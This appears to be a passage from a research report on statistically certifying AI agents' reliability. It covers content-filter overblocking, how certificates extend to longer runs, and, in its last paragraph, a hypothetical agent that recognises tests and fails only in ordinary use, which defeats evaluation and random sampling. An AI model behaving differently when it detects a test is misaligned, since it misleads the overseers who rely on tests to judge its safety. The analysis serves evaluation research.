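Test results also depend on the content filter. When Bhardwaj put contract rules in the prompt, the cloud provider's default filter blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions, apparently because of phrases such as "session termination". The main experiments used a less restrictive filter, so their results don't apply to an agent that uses the default one.

A certificate for short runs doesn't extend to longer ones without an assumption about how the hazard changes during a run. Suppose an agent has a certified 99% chance of completing 100 steps without a hard breach. If that is its true reliability and the hazard is constant, it has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the number of steps taken, the chance is 37%.

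Finally, every method here assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Suppose an agent fails one run in ten in ordinary use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but it recognises 99.9% of tests and never fails those. It would have a 74% chance of completing 2,995 test runs without a failure, the same as an agent that fails one run in 10,000 in both tests and ordinary use. More test runs would eventually reveal a failure, unless the agent recognised every test. Checking a random sample of real runs avoids the problem only if the agent can't tell which runs are in the sample.
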